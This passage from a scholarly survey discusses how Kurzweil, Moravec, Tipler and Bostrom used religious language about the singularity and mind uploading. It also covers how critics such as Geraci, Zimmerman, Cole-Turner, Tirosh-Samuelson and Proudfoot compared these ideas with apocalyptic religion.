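The cosmologist George Ellis, reviewing the book in *Nature*, called it a masterpiece of pseudoscience. But Tipler's definitions did make his claims testable, unlike most promises of resurrection. His theory required the universe to collapse, and he predicted that the Higgs boson, then undiscovered, would have a mass of about 220 GeV (billion electronvolts). In 1998 astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and in 2012 physicists at CERN found the Higgs boson at about 125 GeV. Tipler kept the theory and suggested that future life would undo the acceleration. In 1994 he had been more cautious, writing that he did not yet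 believe in the Omega Point because it had only its beauty in its favour.

Moravec promised much less than Tipler. He described the immortality of transplanted minds as ephemeral, because they would have to keep replacing parts of themselves to compete, until little of the original person was left. He denied that superintelligence is perfection. In *Robot* he expected the beings who leave the earth to compete for space, matter and energy, and he thought that those who fell behind would probably be eaten and their useful thoughts reused by their neighbours. These beings sound more like the quarrelling gods of Greek myth than like the God of Maimonides. Moravec's favourite image for them comes from family life rather than religion, and it offers hope for descendants without promising personal immortality. In a passage that Kurzweil quotes, he calls the robots of the 2040s "children of our minds",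 who will learn our skills and share our values.

### A universe that wakes up

Kurzweil wants to be present at the singularity himself. He expects people to merge with their machines rather than hand the world over to them, and he treats this merger as one stage in a six-epoch history of the universe. Each epoch uses the previous epoch's information-processing methods to create the next.

1. **Physics and chemistry.** Atoms and molecules hold information in their structure.
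2. **Biology.** DNA keeps a record of what evolution has tried.
3. **Brains.** Animals recognise patterns, and humans build models of the world in their heads.
4. **Technology.** Humans make devices that store and process information for them.
5. **Merger.** The knowledge in human brains joins with the speed and capacity of machines. The singularity begins here.
6. **The universe wakes up.** Intelligence spreads out from the earth and rearranges matter and energy everywhere so that they compute as well as physics allows.

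Kurzweil thinks the sixth epoch could be complete before the end of the twenty-second century if our descendants find a way around the speed of light, but that it will otherwise take billions of years. He thinks the faster outcome is more likely, but admits that this is speculation.

Wiley (2017), in *Theologies of Information*, compares these epochs with the six stages of evolution in Teilhard's book. Wiley finds the overlap almost exact and thinks it telling that Kurzweil never mentions Teilhard, whose name appeared repeatedly in *Wired* in the 1990s. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books also noticed the resemblance but saw no sign that Kurzweil knew of Teilhard. Kurzweil's silence is compatible with either view. The two schemes differ in that Teilhard considered it essential that Omega already exists, while Kurzweil's universe has no mind behind it at the start.

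Kurzweil explains this in one of the book's invented conversations. A character called Molly, who lives in 2004, asks him several times whether he believes in God. He finally offers to let "God" mean the universe, and says that the universe is "not conscious—yet". Molly points out that this reverses the familiar idea of a creator who started everything and then withdrew, because Kurzweil's conscious universe will "bow in" at the end.

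Kurzweil treats the word "spirit" similarly, taking "spiritual" to mean "containing spirit", and spirit to mean consciousness. When he writes that the singularity will "infuse the universe with spirit", he means matter that is now dumb will become part of something conscious. By his own account this can't be a prediction in physics. He insists elsewhere in the book that no objective test can show for certain whether anything is conscious, because scientists can measure brains and behaviour but not experience. Yet he tells Molly that the awakening of the universe is less a belief than "an informed understanding", based on the same science that shows there is a universe. Science might show that the universe computes and behaves intelligently, but whether it is conscious would remain, as he says of machines, a question for philosophy.

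Kurzweil had worded this more carefully in 1999, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis* (Cannon 2014) collects the book's main religious passages. Kurzweil predicted there that machines will claim to have spiritual experiences, that people will believe them, and that the machines will go to real and virtual houses of worship to meditate and pray. These are forecasts about behaviour and opinion that anyone could check. He also expected scientists to discover what happens in the brain during spiritual experiences, so that people could bring them on at will and make them stronger. Huxley had hoped that people would learn a technique for mystical ecstasy, and Kurzweil in effect proposed to automate it. He described such an experience as a feeling of sensing "a deeper reality", but producing that feeling reliably by machine would not show whether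 a deeper reality exists.

Kurzweil writes that evolution moves towards greater complexity, elegance, knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love. He says monotheists describe God as having all of these without limit, and concludes that evolution "moves inexorably toward this conception of God", although it never quite gets there.

Kurzweil writes that evolution moves toward God but never becomes infinite, and he gives his reason in an appendix. There he considers an equation in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own square and becomes infinite at a fixed date. He prefers a curve that stays finite, because the universe seems to contain only a finite amount of matter and energy. He puts its total capacity at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, compared with about 10¹⁶ for a human brain. Because every finite number is infinitely far from infinity, "toward" can mean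 only that the capacity increases.

Kurzweil also doesn't measure everything on the list. He fills many pages with graphs of computing power but gives no data on love. He concedes that even order, which he thinks evolution increases, is hard to measure, because one has to decide in each case what counts as success. He also warns that the singularity will make people better able to act on their destructive inclinations. This is a good reason to doubt that love will grow along with intelligence, and he does not address it when he makes the comparison with God.

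Kurzweil uses "transcendence" even more broadly. He takes it to mean going beyond, as patterns do when they turn ordinary material into something more. Random strokes on a canvas are just paint, but in the right arrangement they become art. He finds transcendence in waterfalls, snowflakes, trees bending in the wind and well-designed machines, and says that the singularity will deepen it. A definition that includes snowflakes is too broad to support his larger claims. A reader who agrees that a painting is more than its paint may feel that this supports the hope of going beyond death, but that hope needs separate arguments about ageing, brain scanning and identity.

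The philosopher and mathematician William Dembski noticed the change of meaning in *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, his First Things essay on the 1999 book. He described humans who go beyond themselves only by moving into "more efficient forms of matter". He also argued that no machine could be spiritual in the traditional sense, because a machine consists entirely of its parts and their interactions. If God acted on it to make his presence known, something other than its parts would explain its state, and it would no longer be a machine. A machine could therefore become aware of God only through its own workings. Dembski thought this an impoverished kind of spirituality, since believers hope for a God who freely reveals himself to them.

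Kurzweil replied that Dembski had assumed his conclusion by supposing that God communes only with biological humans. Kurzweil is right that the argument depends almost entirely on the definition of a machine. Readers of the Bible who accept that God once spoke from a burning bush should not find it much harder to accept that he could speak through a computer. But Dembski was right about the word "transcendence", which in his sense requires somebody outside the material world to make contact. Kurzweil offers better arrangements within that world, which a person who longs for such contact will not necessarily want.

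### "We need a new religion"

The writer George Gilder described Kurzweil's views as "a substitute vision for those who have lost faith" in the usual object of religious belief. Kurzweil called the remark understandable, because there are at least apparent similarities between waiting for the singularity and waiting for the transformations that religions promise. But he denied that he had been looking for a replacement for religion.

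Kurzweil wrote that he came to the subject as an inventor in the 1970s, when he noticed that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong and began to track how fast different technologies were improving. His models of these trends grew into a theory of technological evolution, which raised questions about death and the purpose of life that religions had also tried to answer. He concluded that being a "Singularitarian", his word for someone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life, is "not a matter of faith but one of understanding". He agreed with Max More that the world did not need another dogma, and added that it did not need another cult.

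*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) includes a dialogue between Kurzweil and Bill Gates, printed with Gates's permission. Gates says he agrees with Kurzweil 99 per cent, but calls his optimism "almost a religious faith". Kurzweil answers, "we need a new religion." It would keep the respect for consciousness found in the old religions and add the importance of knowledge, from the arts and sciences. Gates thinks it needs a charismatic leader. Kurzweil considers that part of the old model and suggests a charismatic operating system instead, which Gates says we already have. When Gates asks whether the new religion has a God, Kurzweil says, "Not yet, but there will be."

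Much of this is banter, but Kurzweil is serious about death. He thinks a principal role of religion has been "deathist rationalization", which means making death seem a good thing because until recently people could do little else about it. He regards a person as a profound pattern of knowledge, and each death as the loss of that pattern. The purpose of his new religion would therefore be to prevent death rather than to console people about it. He is not quite consistent about how long people could live. Early in the book he says that we will be able to live as long as we want, and notes that this is "subtly different" from living forever. Later he announces that we already have the means to "live long enough to live forever", which is much closer to a preacher's promise than his earlier claim about medicine and backup copies.

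Kurzweil's denial of faith is partly a claim about his own history, and there is no good reason to doubt it. He did track technology for business purposes. He also reports an unusual religious education. His parents, who had fled the Holocaust, sent him to a Unitarian church that spent six months on one religion before moving on to the next. His grandfather once returned from Europe and described with reverence how he had handled manuscripts by Leonardo da Vinci. Kurzweil says that this veneration for human ideas was the religion he was raised with. He writes that he became aware of the singularity through "a progressive awakening", and that anyone who truly understands it will see their own life differently. Religious converts talk this way, but so do people who have just received a bad diagnosis.

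The evidence for Kurzweil's views is uneven. He has decades of data on the price of computing, but much less evidence that software will match the brain on schedule, and hardly any that the universe will become conscious or that evolution leads to love. He uses the word "understanding" for all of these views, though it may fit only what he says about the price of computing.

Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, has no objection to the religious language and thinks it made Kurzweil's reputation. He says Kurzweil was a successful inventor for years but became widely known as a thinker only after he began to write about spirit and God. The order of events is right, since Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, had no religious word in its title. But between that book and *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a computer beat the world chess champion and the internet spread around the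 world, and either could also have won him readers.

### What the future cannot tell us

In 2002 Gilder and Jay Richards, both of the Discovery Institute in Seattle, introduced a book in which several critics challenged Kurzweil and he replied. In his reply to Gilder and Richards, Kurzweil wrote of a God beyond "finite language". This claim of ineffability is about God, and he was usually more confident when writing about the singularity.

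In 2005 Kurzweil compared the singularity to the sun, writing that it is hard to look at directly and that we had better "squint at it out of the corners of our eyes". Mystics have often used the same image for God, whose light is too strong for human eyes. Kurzweil still described the future at great length. He reported that some people think we cannot comprehend the singularity at all, but he found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look past its event horizon. He thought humans are good enough at abstract reasoning to say meaningful things about what lies beyond.

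Kurzweil supports this with the physics of black holes. Nobody has been inside one, yet physicists have worked out a good deal about them. Black holes also emit a faint glow, called Hawking radiation, which may carry coded information about their contents. Kurzweil also treats the horizon as temporary. He thinks the singularity will look like a break in history to people whose brains have not changed, but he expects people to become much more intelligent as it happens and to understand it.

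Kurzweil's characters are less sure. When Molly asks what the universe will do once it has woken up, Charles Darwin replies that this is like bacteria asking one another what humans will do. He says the bacteria would answer that humans will eat, avoid danger and procreate. Molly protests that humans also make art and music. She is right, but the bacteria's forecast is also true, even though they could never understand humans.

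Nick Bostrom made a similar point in Hanson's 1998 debate, where he left open how life among superintelligences would feel. He wrote about that feeling in *Letter from Utopia* (2008), in which a posthuman writes to present-day humans as one of their possible futures and begs them to bring it into existence. The posthuman recommends three changes: making life secure against ageing and accident, expanding the mind, and raising well-being far above its present level.

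"Letter from Utopia" is full of religious words. In the version that Bostrom revised in 2020, the posthuman speaks of the soul, of epiphany and beatitude, and of a "sacred frenzy" that would seize us if we knew what we were missing. Near the end comes a series of questions and answers in the style of a catechism. The answer to "What is Guilt in Utopia?" is the knowledge that Utopia could have been created sooner. Nearly all of this religious language is metaphorical. The posthuman says that prayer-like methods such as meditation, incantation and wishful thinking will not get anyone to Utopia, and asks for "a reconfigured physical situation through technology". The posthuman also puts a limit on immortality, saying that any death before the heat death of the universe is premature if life is good, but that death still surrounds all life in the end.

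When the posthuman tries to say how life in Utopia feels, however, it stops using metaphor and claims that the feeling is ineffable. It tells the reader that "happiness" and "bliss" are words for human experience, "like arrows shot at the moon". It says that its feelings are as far beyond feelings as its thoughts are beyond thoughts, and that what it has is "not more of what you have". Bostrom worked on this passage for years. The blog In the Medieval Middle (2007) quotes an early version in which the posthuman complains that "language abandons me". In another early text, the posthuman asks what language could express such happiness, then wishes it were a better writer. That wish weakens the claim of ineffability, because if skill would help, the happiness is only very hard to describe.

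In the 2020 version of the letter, Bostrom gives a better reason why posthuman bliss is hard to describe. The posthuman asks the reader to imagine a world without music, then points out that we owe music to our ears as much as to the lyre, and that there may be other harmonies around us that we lack the ears to hear. Someone born deaf can learn the physics of sound and read a score, and still not know what a symphony sounds like. In the same way, we lack the capacity for this bliss, not just the words for it. Bostrom therefore claims only that the experience is beyond human beings as they are now. The posthuman and its contemporaries presumably discuss their bliss without trouble, and we could join in after the right changes to our brains. The posthuman promises that nobody will meet "a wall of blinding light" on the way, and that the change can be as gradual as a baby's growth into an adult.

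Bostrom is also less certain than Kurzweil that any of this will happen. Kurzweil calls becoming intelligent the universe's "destiny" and thinks that two world wars had no effect on the trends that lead there. Bostrom's posthuman is only a possible future and pleads to be made real. It warns that the pursuit of utopia may bring out the worst in people, and that many a moth has burned on its way to a brighter future.

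In Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", a posthuman tries to persuade readers who cannot understand what it offers by asking them to remember the best moment of their lives. It then says that this moment is no closer to life in Utopia than the word "sun", written in yellow ink, is to the sun. The memory is meant to point readers towards Utopia, and beyond that the posthuman can offer only its "assurance that there is something here". Someone who had been to Utopia could give that assurance, but Bostrom has not been there and the posthuman is his invention.

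## Critics and scholars compare the singularity with apocalyptic religion (2000–2012)

Kurzweil denied that he was looking for a substitute for religion, but many readers thought he had found one. Novelists and programmers were the first to say so, as a joke. Between 2006 and 2012, scholars of religion argued seriously that futurists had adopted the beliefs of a religious tradition along with its language.

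### "The rapture of the nerds"

Many evangelical Protestants in the United States expect the rapture, when Christ will lift living believers into the air and leave everyone else behind. The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod applied the word to the singularity in *The Cassini Division* (1998), whose narrator despises a community of people who have uploaded themselves. Shalizi (1999) titled his review of the novel *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. Later writers mostly changed "the Rapture for Nerds" to "the rapture of the nerds".

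MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, an online discussion (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), the novelist Charles Stross recalled MacLeod saying that he had picked it up elsewhere. Stross and Cory Doctorow had by then used it as the title of a novel. Futurists also made the joke about themselves. Red Herring (1999), a magazine about the technology business, reported that the Extropians called the changes they expected by the 2030s "the technorapture". In *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, a message to fellow futurists, Hanson (2000) observed without bitterness that "people like us are clearly the bad guys in the book". The uploaded nerds in MacLeod's novel do get their rapture, so he was not mocking them for a failed forecast.

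In "One Half of a Manifesto" (2000), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". Its adherents hold that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are nothing more than such patterns, and that computers will soon take control of matter and life. Lanier treated the last belief as an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world. His main objection, however, was technical. He argued that programs stayed clumsy and broke easily even as chips got faster, which was a fair description of software in 2000.

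In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine that went to more than 385,000 engineers and other professionals, published a special report on the singularity. Vinge and Hanson wrote in favour. The science writer John Horgan called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one and quoted MacLeod's phrase. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, wrote in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that most contributors agreed a computer could in principle equal the brain, but thought this would take centuries. He took the report as proof that engineers considered the subject worth debating. The report is weaker evidence that engineers believed in the singularity, since most of the contributors argued against it.

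In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one book of the kind Moravec and Kurzweil wrote. But when he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed such ideas before. Lanier was probably exaggerating in 2010 when he said that singularity books were as common in computer science departments as rapture pictures were in evangelical bookshops.

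### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) explains that an apocalypse is strictly a text that reports a divine revelation, though in everyday speech the word means a catastrophe. People with an apocalyptic outlook expect the present world to end soon and a perfected one to replace it. Geraci coined the term "Apocalyptic AI" for popular science books that promise immortality through uploading and the return of the dead as high-fidelity copies.

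Geraci compared ancient texts with modern ones. The ancient texts are Jewish works such as 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, together with the letters of St Paul and the Book of Revelation. The modern texts are mainly four books, Moravec's *Mind Children* and *Robot* and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008) lists three features of early apocalyptic belief: alienation from the world, desire for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies in which to live there. Geraci later added a fourth, the division of the world into two opposed parts, which explains the alienation.

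| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil, as Geraci reads them |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | Good people suffer under evil powers | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| A new world | A kingdom that God founds, free of evil | Cyberspace, and in the end a universe that thinks |
| Purified bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Robot bodies at first, then virtual ones |
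| What brings the change | God's plan | Evolution |

According to Geraci, both groups expect a change that is coming soon, cannot be stopped, and is good. Moravec called the loss of knowledge and function the worst aspect of personal death, and Geraci sees this as the despair from which the new world offers rescue. Geraci and Robinson also see "obvious influence" in the order of events. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God replaces heaven and earth. In Moravec's forecast, robots first support people in a comfortable tribal life, which Geraci compares to the Garden of Eden, and machine intelligence spreads through the universe only later.

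The parallel is closest for the new world and the new bodies, and weakest for the division that is supposed to produce the rest. Jewish writers composed 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, and asked why God let the wicked prosper. Their answer includes a judgement at which God punishes some people and rewards others. Moravec and Kurzweil describe no such judgement, because they treat the brain's slowness as a limitation for which nobody is to blame. Contempt for the body is also more typical of the Gnostics, ancient sects that thought an inferior god had made the material world, than of Paul, who expected God to transform bodies. Several Christian critics of transhumanism have preferred the comparison with Gnosticism. Some of Geraci's modern authors don't fit the parallel either. The roboticist Kevin Warwick, whom he counts among the supporting writers,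 expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

Geraci states his historical claim more strongly in some places than in others. In one place he writes that belief in uploading and transcendent machines is the "result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". According to the summary of his book, Geraci (2010), *Apocalyptic AI*, such views "borrow from" those traditions. He also argues that the authors, nearly all of whom reject the God of the Bible, use biblical themes of salvation to give their books authority. An author could do this even if he had reached his forecast by other means. Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted from studying ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots, but he thinks that studying it explains the desire afterwards.

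He does not conclude that the forecasts are false, and says they matter whether or not they are plausible because they affect what governments and investors fund. A US congressional committee cited Kurzweil and the singularity in a 2007 report on nanotechnology. In 2009 more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate course at Singularity University, which Kurzweil had helped to found on a NASA site in California with money from Google. These examples show how far the ideas had spread, though they are not evidence of where the ideas came from.

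### Japan and India

Geraci argues that the hope of leaving the body for a machine comes from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief. His best evidence is Japan, which has advanced robots but a different religious history and, as one would expect if he is right, different hopes.

In Shinto, the indigenous religion of Japan, *kami* is a sacred power that can be present in trees, rocks and rivers, and also in things that people make. Buddhists in some schools believe that everything shares in the Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. A robot can therefore be sacred without people having to escape into it. Geraci reports that when a golden automaton went on show in 1928 to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession, some visitors prayed to it. When factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed a ceremony and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Minoru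 Asada told an interviewer that Japanese people think of a machine as "a friend or partner".

Geraci qualifies the most famous example, the engineer Masahiro Mori's claim that robots have the Buddha-nature, which journalists have often repeated. Mori also denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. His claim does not set robots apart, since the Buddha-nature is in everything, and parts of Japan also hold annual rites for printing blocks.

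The contrast with Japan partly supports Geraci, because it shows that people can build robots and give them religious meaning without promising anyone a new body in cyberspace. It does not show that religion causes the difference, since Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and Geraci compares a few American bestsellers with Japanese ceremonies and remarks by engineers. Religious explanations can also be accepted too easily. Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, writes that American roboticists avoided human-shaped robots because they wanted to transcend the body. But wheels are also cheaper than legs, and several American companies have since begun to build humanoid robots, though there has been no obvious change in religion.

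Japanese storytellers have also imagined minds that leave the body. In the animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), a cyborg police officer merges with a program that exists on the network. A critic of Geraci could cite this as the same idea in another culture, but the officer then quotes St Paul's first letter to the Corinthians. Ideas spread between cultures, so a clean comparison is hard to find.

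India would make a better test than a single contrast with Japan, because it has a large computer industry and religious traditions in which people hope for release from rebirth rather than for a new earth. In 2010 Geraci wrote that "we have no idea" how those traditions might affect robotics there, and asked for fieldwork. He later wrote a book comparing India and the United States. In an extract, *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, he still traces the salvation that technology promises to Christian theology and the apocalyptic thinking of medieval Europe.

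Other scholars doubt that religion should be studied in isolation. In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, Ali argues that Geraci misses a great deal by studying religion apart from race. Geraci and Robinson published the critique in their symposium and accepted that it exposed limits in Geraci's analysis, including its neglect of colonial history.

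### Technology as an object of faith

Before Geraci published his thesis, DeLashmutt's *A Better Life Through Information Technology?* (2006) examined Moravec, Tipler and Kurzweil from a Christian theologian's perspective. DeLashmutt was more interested in what they expected of technology than in where their ideas came from. He thinks the three have made computers their "ultimate concern", the theologian Paul Tillich's term for whatever a person takes completely seriously and looks to for fulfilment. He calls the result a techno-theology, in which people hope for salvation through machines, and contrasts it with a theology of technology, in which people consider the purpose of machines in the light of faith.

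DeLashmutt explains the mistake by distinguishing what a technology does from how it makes people feel. A ship carries cargo, and it may also fill an onlooker with awe. The awe is appropriate as long as it extends to the ship's builders and purpose. It becomes a mistake when people direct it at the object alone and begin to expect from the object what they once expected from God.

He also shows where the likeness to Christianity ends. Uploading would at best postpone death, which "still awaits its claim" however long the delay. Christians believe that Christ defeated death by going through it, and that believers must go through it too. On this view, someone who avoided death for ever would miss salvation. This counts against the claim that Kurzweil merely restates Christian doctrine, but it is not an objection for someone who simply wants to go on living.

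DeLashmutt is less fair to the forecasts themselves. He says Kurzweil reasons that technology must be able to overcome death because we need it to, and bases everything on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil does treat the need as a reason for confidence, but he also presents decades of data and regards Moore's law as one case of a wider acceleration that he expects to continue when chips stop improving.

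### From deification to Hegel

In *The Singularity: A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?* (2008), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that posthumanists draw on a different source, the Christian doctrine of *theosis*, or deification. It holds that God became human so that humans could become like God. Early Christians saw this as a gift that people could prepare for by prayer and penitence but could not bring about.

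Zimmerman follows the idea to Martin Luther, who preached in 1515 that God becomes man in order that man should become God. Luther still insisted that God must reach down, because fallen humans could achieve nothing by their own works. The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who trained in Lutheran theology, instead made God depend on humans. In his system God, or Spirit, starts out incomplete and becomes fully God through history. Spirit first takes the form of nature, which Hegel describes as petrified intelligence, and comes to know itself only through human beings as they understand the world.

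This resembles Kurzweil's idea that the universe will wake up, but Zimmerman notes two differences. Hegel gave technology a much smaller part, and he thought humans would complete the process, whereas Kurzweil expects them to hand it on to posthumans. Zimmerman also sees a moral danger in the resemblance. Hegel wrote that great historical figures must trample many an innocent flower on their way, and people who believe they are helping the universe to become conscious might likewise excuse a good deal of harm to others.

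Zimmerman explains features that Geraci's comparison leaves out, above all the idea that God does not exist until the end, which no ancient apocalypse contains. But Zimmerman says only that posthumanists draw on this tradition "wittingly or unwittingly", and a reader can hardly disprove unwitting influence. Four years later Tirosh-Samuelson summarised Zimmerman as arguing that Kurzweil's vision is "deeply indebted" to Hegel, which makes the connection sound better documented than it is. Hegel's ideas could have reached Kurzweil through the American writer Ralph Waldo Emerson. Zimmerman mentions that German philosophy influenced Emerson, who also thought that humans had access to the mind of the creator. Emerson had been a Unitarian minister, and Kurzweil grew up attending a Unitarian church.

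### Kurzweil beside Hal Lindsey

The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner took the rapture in MacLeod's joke literally. He compared *The Singularity Is Near* with popular American Christian books, above all *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) by the evangelist Hal Lindsey and Carole C. Carlson, rather than with ancient texts. He compared their accounts of what will change, what will cause the change, and in what order it will happen.

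In Lindsey's timetable, Christ first takes believers up from the earth "without benefit of science, space suits, or interplanetary rockets". Seven years of tribulation follow, in which a false saviour brings peace and then war. Christ then returns, rules for a thousand years, puts down a last revolt, and takes apart the atoms of the galaxy to build a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil's sequence runs from faster computers to uploading, then to the singularity and a universe full of intelligence. He also discusses the futurist John Smart's proposal that advanced civilisations create a new universe and leave this one, an idea that reminded Cole-Turner of the rapture.

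Cole-Turner concludes that Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect great changes within a generation, in distinct stages that we can know in advance. Lindsey suggested that the changes could take place within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948. The two men disagree almost completely about the cause. Lindsey believes that only God can rescue the world and that technology mostly makes things worse, while Kurzweil believes that technology will rescue it. Tirosh-Samuelson misses this difference when she cites Cole-Turner's work to show that evangelicals are optimistic about technology.

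The books Cole-Turner chose also contain a parallel in how they describe heaven. Lindsey promises "indescribable beauty" there. The pastor Rick Warren writes that our brains cannot handle the wonder of heaven, and Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" also makes a claim about the limits of human brains.

Cole-Turner claims less about history than Geraci does. He suggests that centuries of religious expectation may have created a culture of "perpetual discontent", or that advocates of new technology may be inventing a new religion, but does not choose between these explanations.

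### A secularist faith

Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought, asks whether transhumanism serves as a religion for its followers. She describes it as a "secularist faith" that turns religious hopes into technical projects and treats technology as a means of salvation. She starts with Huxley's religion without revelation, then turns to two of his friends, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal, both communists, and compares their faith in science to religious devotion.

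She separates transhumanists who want better drugs, longer lives and safer genes, whom she considers secular, from those who look forward to immortality in computers. She finds apocalyptic religion only in the second group. Her distinction is useful because critics often expect people who want a cure for ageing to defend Moravec's plans for the universe.

As she says, whether even the second group has a religion depends on the definition. Transhumanists have authoritative books, leaders, a moral outlook and a story about where history is going. They have no gods to pray to, and Tirosh-Samuelson says only that they will "eventually" develop rituals. Communists also had books, leaders and a story about history, as well as public rituals such as parades. A definition based on what a belief does for people therefore covers many political movements, so the fact that transhumanism meets it is little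 evidence of a special link with Christianity.

### Borrowing, shared culture or independent invention

The best evidence that a futurist borrowed from scripture would be a detail that makes sense in scripture but has no technical reason to be in a forecast, such as a reign of exactly a thousand years or a judgement that divides the saved from the damned. Other similarities could arise independently, just as two students can reach the same right answer without copying but are unlikely to make the same strange error. Footnotes, letters and memoirs would also help show borrowing.

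By this standard, Tipler borrowed directly, naming his Omega Point after Teilhard's. He also argued that his theory agreed with the Protestant theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg. DeLashmutt quotes Pannenberg's cautious reply that Christians do not need computers to hope for resurrection, but that life in the universe might take the course Tipler describes. Fedorov did not need to borrow because he was a believer.

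For Moravec and Kurzweil the evidence is much thinner. The details critics find most telling usually have a technical reason. Moravec puts a comfortable age of robot servants before the age of superior machines because he expects robots to be useful before they are highly intelligent. Smart's idea that civilisations depart is meant to explain why astronomers have found no sign of any others. Good derived his intelligence explosion, the most dramatic part of the story, from premises about who designs machines.

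Shared culture is a more modest explanation. Writers who grew up among Jews and Christians know what "heaven" and "resurrection" suggest, and can use the words without having read 4 Ezra. This explains the vocabulary well, and Geraci's Japanese material supports it. To show that culture also shaped the forecasts, someone would have to compare many futurists from different religious backgrounds and find that their predictions vary with their religions. Geraci began with one country and said the work required much more data.

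The third possibility is that people who want the same things imagine similar ways of getting them. Gregory Jordan, a transhumanist whom Tirosh-Samuelson discusses, explains the similarities by "fundamental human ambitions, desires, and longing". Chinese emperors who did not know the Book of Revelation swallowed poisonous elixirs in the hope of living for ever. Kurzweil told *Rolling Stone* that technology might one day bring back his dead father. Tirosh-Samuelson connects this with the resurrection of the dead in Judaism and Christianity, but a son can want his dead father back without holding any religious doctrine. Longing explains the wish for immortality better than it explains the belief that immortality will arrive by a certain decade. That belief has to be explained by either apocalyptic habits of thought or Kurzweil's graphs.

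### Futurists who reject the comparison and futurists who welcome it

Most transhumanists called themselves secular. Bostrom described the movement as an extension of secular humanism, and many members of the World Transhumanist Association were atheists who had little patience with religion. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, who worked at the United States National Science Foundation, saw transhumanism and religion as competitors. He predicted that technological immortality would put religions "largely out of business" and worried that fanatics would break into archives of stored personalities and erase them.

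Others thought the label would do harm. In 2011 Matthew Bailey wrote in *H+ Magazine*, a transhumanist publication, that the singularity "is NOT a Religion!" According to Cannon's *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011), Bailey accepted that many people have a blind faith that the singularity will turn out well, and that religious people can believe in it. But he worried that if its supporters treated it as a religious idea, everyone else would take it less seriously.

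Some transhumanists wanted more religion. Jordan urged the movement to define itself as a religion, with art, symbols and a sense of awe but no dogma. The sociologist James Hughes showed that transhumanism could be compatible with established faiths and hoped that believers would help make human enhancement safe and available to everyone.

The Mormon Transhumanist Association went furthest, becoming the first religious affiliate of the World Transhumanist Association. Many Mormons believe that people can progress without end and become like God, and that God himself progresses. They learned Zimmerman's *theosis* at church and have no reason to hide it. Lincoln Cannon, then the association's president, called Mormonism the most transhumanist religion. A scholar can document this link between religion and futurism by asking members, but it mainly shows how believers came to welcome ideas about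 technology. It does not show that Moravec or Kurzweil got those ideas from believers.

Cannon agreed with Bailey that the singularity is not in itself a religion, but he did not see why a likeness to religion should be a fault. He rejected blind faith and recommended a practical faith that people can work towards a good outcome if they take the risks seriously. He also thought that nothing is more motivating than religion for people who feel its weight, and he expected the religious view of the future to win for that reason. His argument leaves open whether a singularity will happen. He asked whether he was a heretic, since he did not necessarily count himself a believer in the singularity and thought it depended on the definition.

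## Diane Proudfoot's argument that futurists promise what they cannot describe (2012)

Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, asked whether futurists' hopes make sense, whereas scholars of religion mostly asked where those hopes came from. In "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?", published in Eden and colleagues' collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), she argues that people who promise immortality in software face much the same philosophical difficulties as the religions they hope to improve on, and that they rely on faith as much as on science.

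### Techno-supernaturalism

Proudfoot begins with Huxley, who thought scientific progress had made belief in gods and spirits untenable and wanted a religion centred on evolution instead. She sees Kurzweil's account of the singularity as a prototype of that religion. She calls the outlook techno-supernaturalism, a fusion of science and religion that promises immortality through computing. Her main targets are Kurzweil, Moravec, Tipler and Bostrom. She does not apply the label to everyone who thinks uploading is feasible, and excludes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, for example, although he made similar claims about uploading.

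These writers replace one part of traditional religion after another with something technical. The soul becomes a program, and the resurrection becomes a simulation run by superintelligent machines. Maimonides called the body "only the carrier of the soul" and expected people to live in the world to come as souls without bodies, like the angels. Moravec's uploads also leave their original bodies behind. In the Acts of the Apostles, St Paul tells the Athenians that people live and move in God, while Moravec expects the dead to live on inside vast artificial minds as "valued houseguests". Proudfoot says in a footnote that the match with Maimonides is incomplete, because he also believed that God could first return souls to their bodies for another long life.

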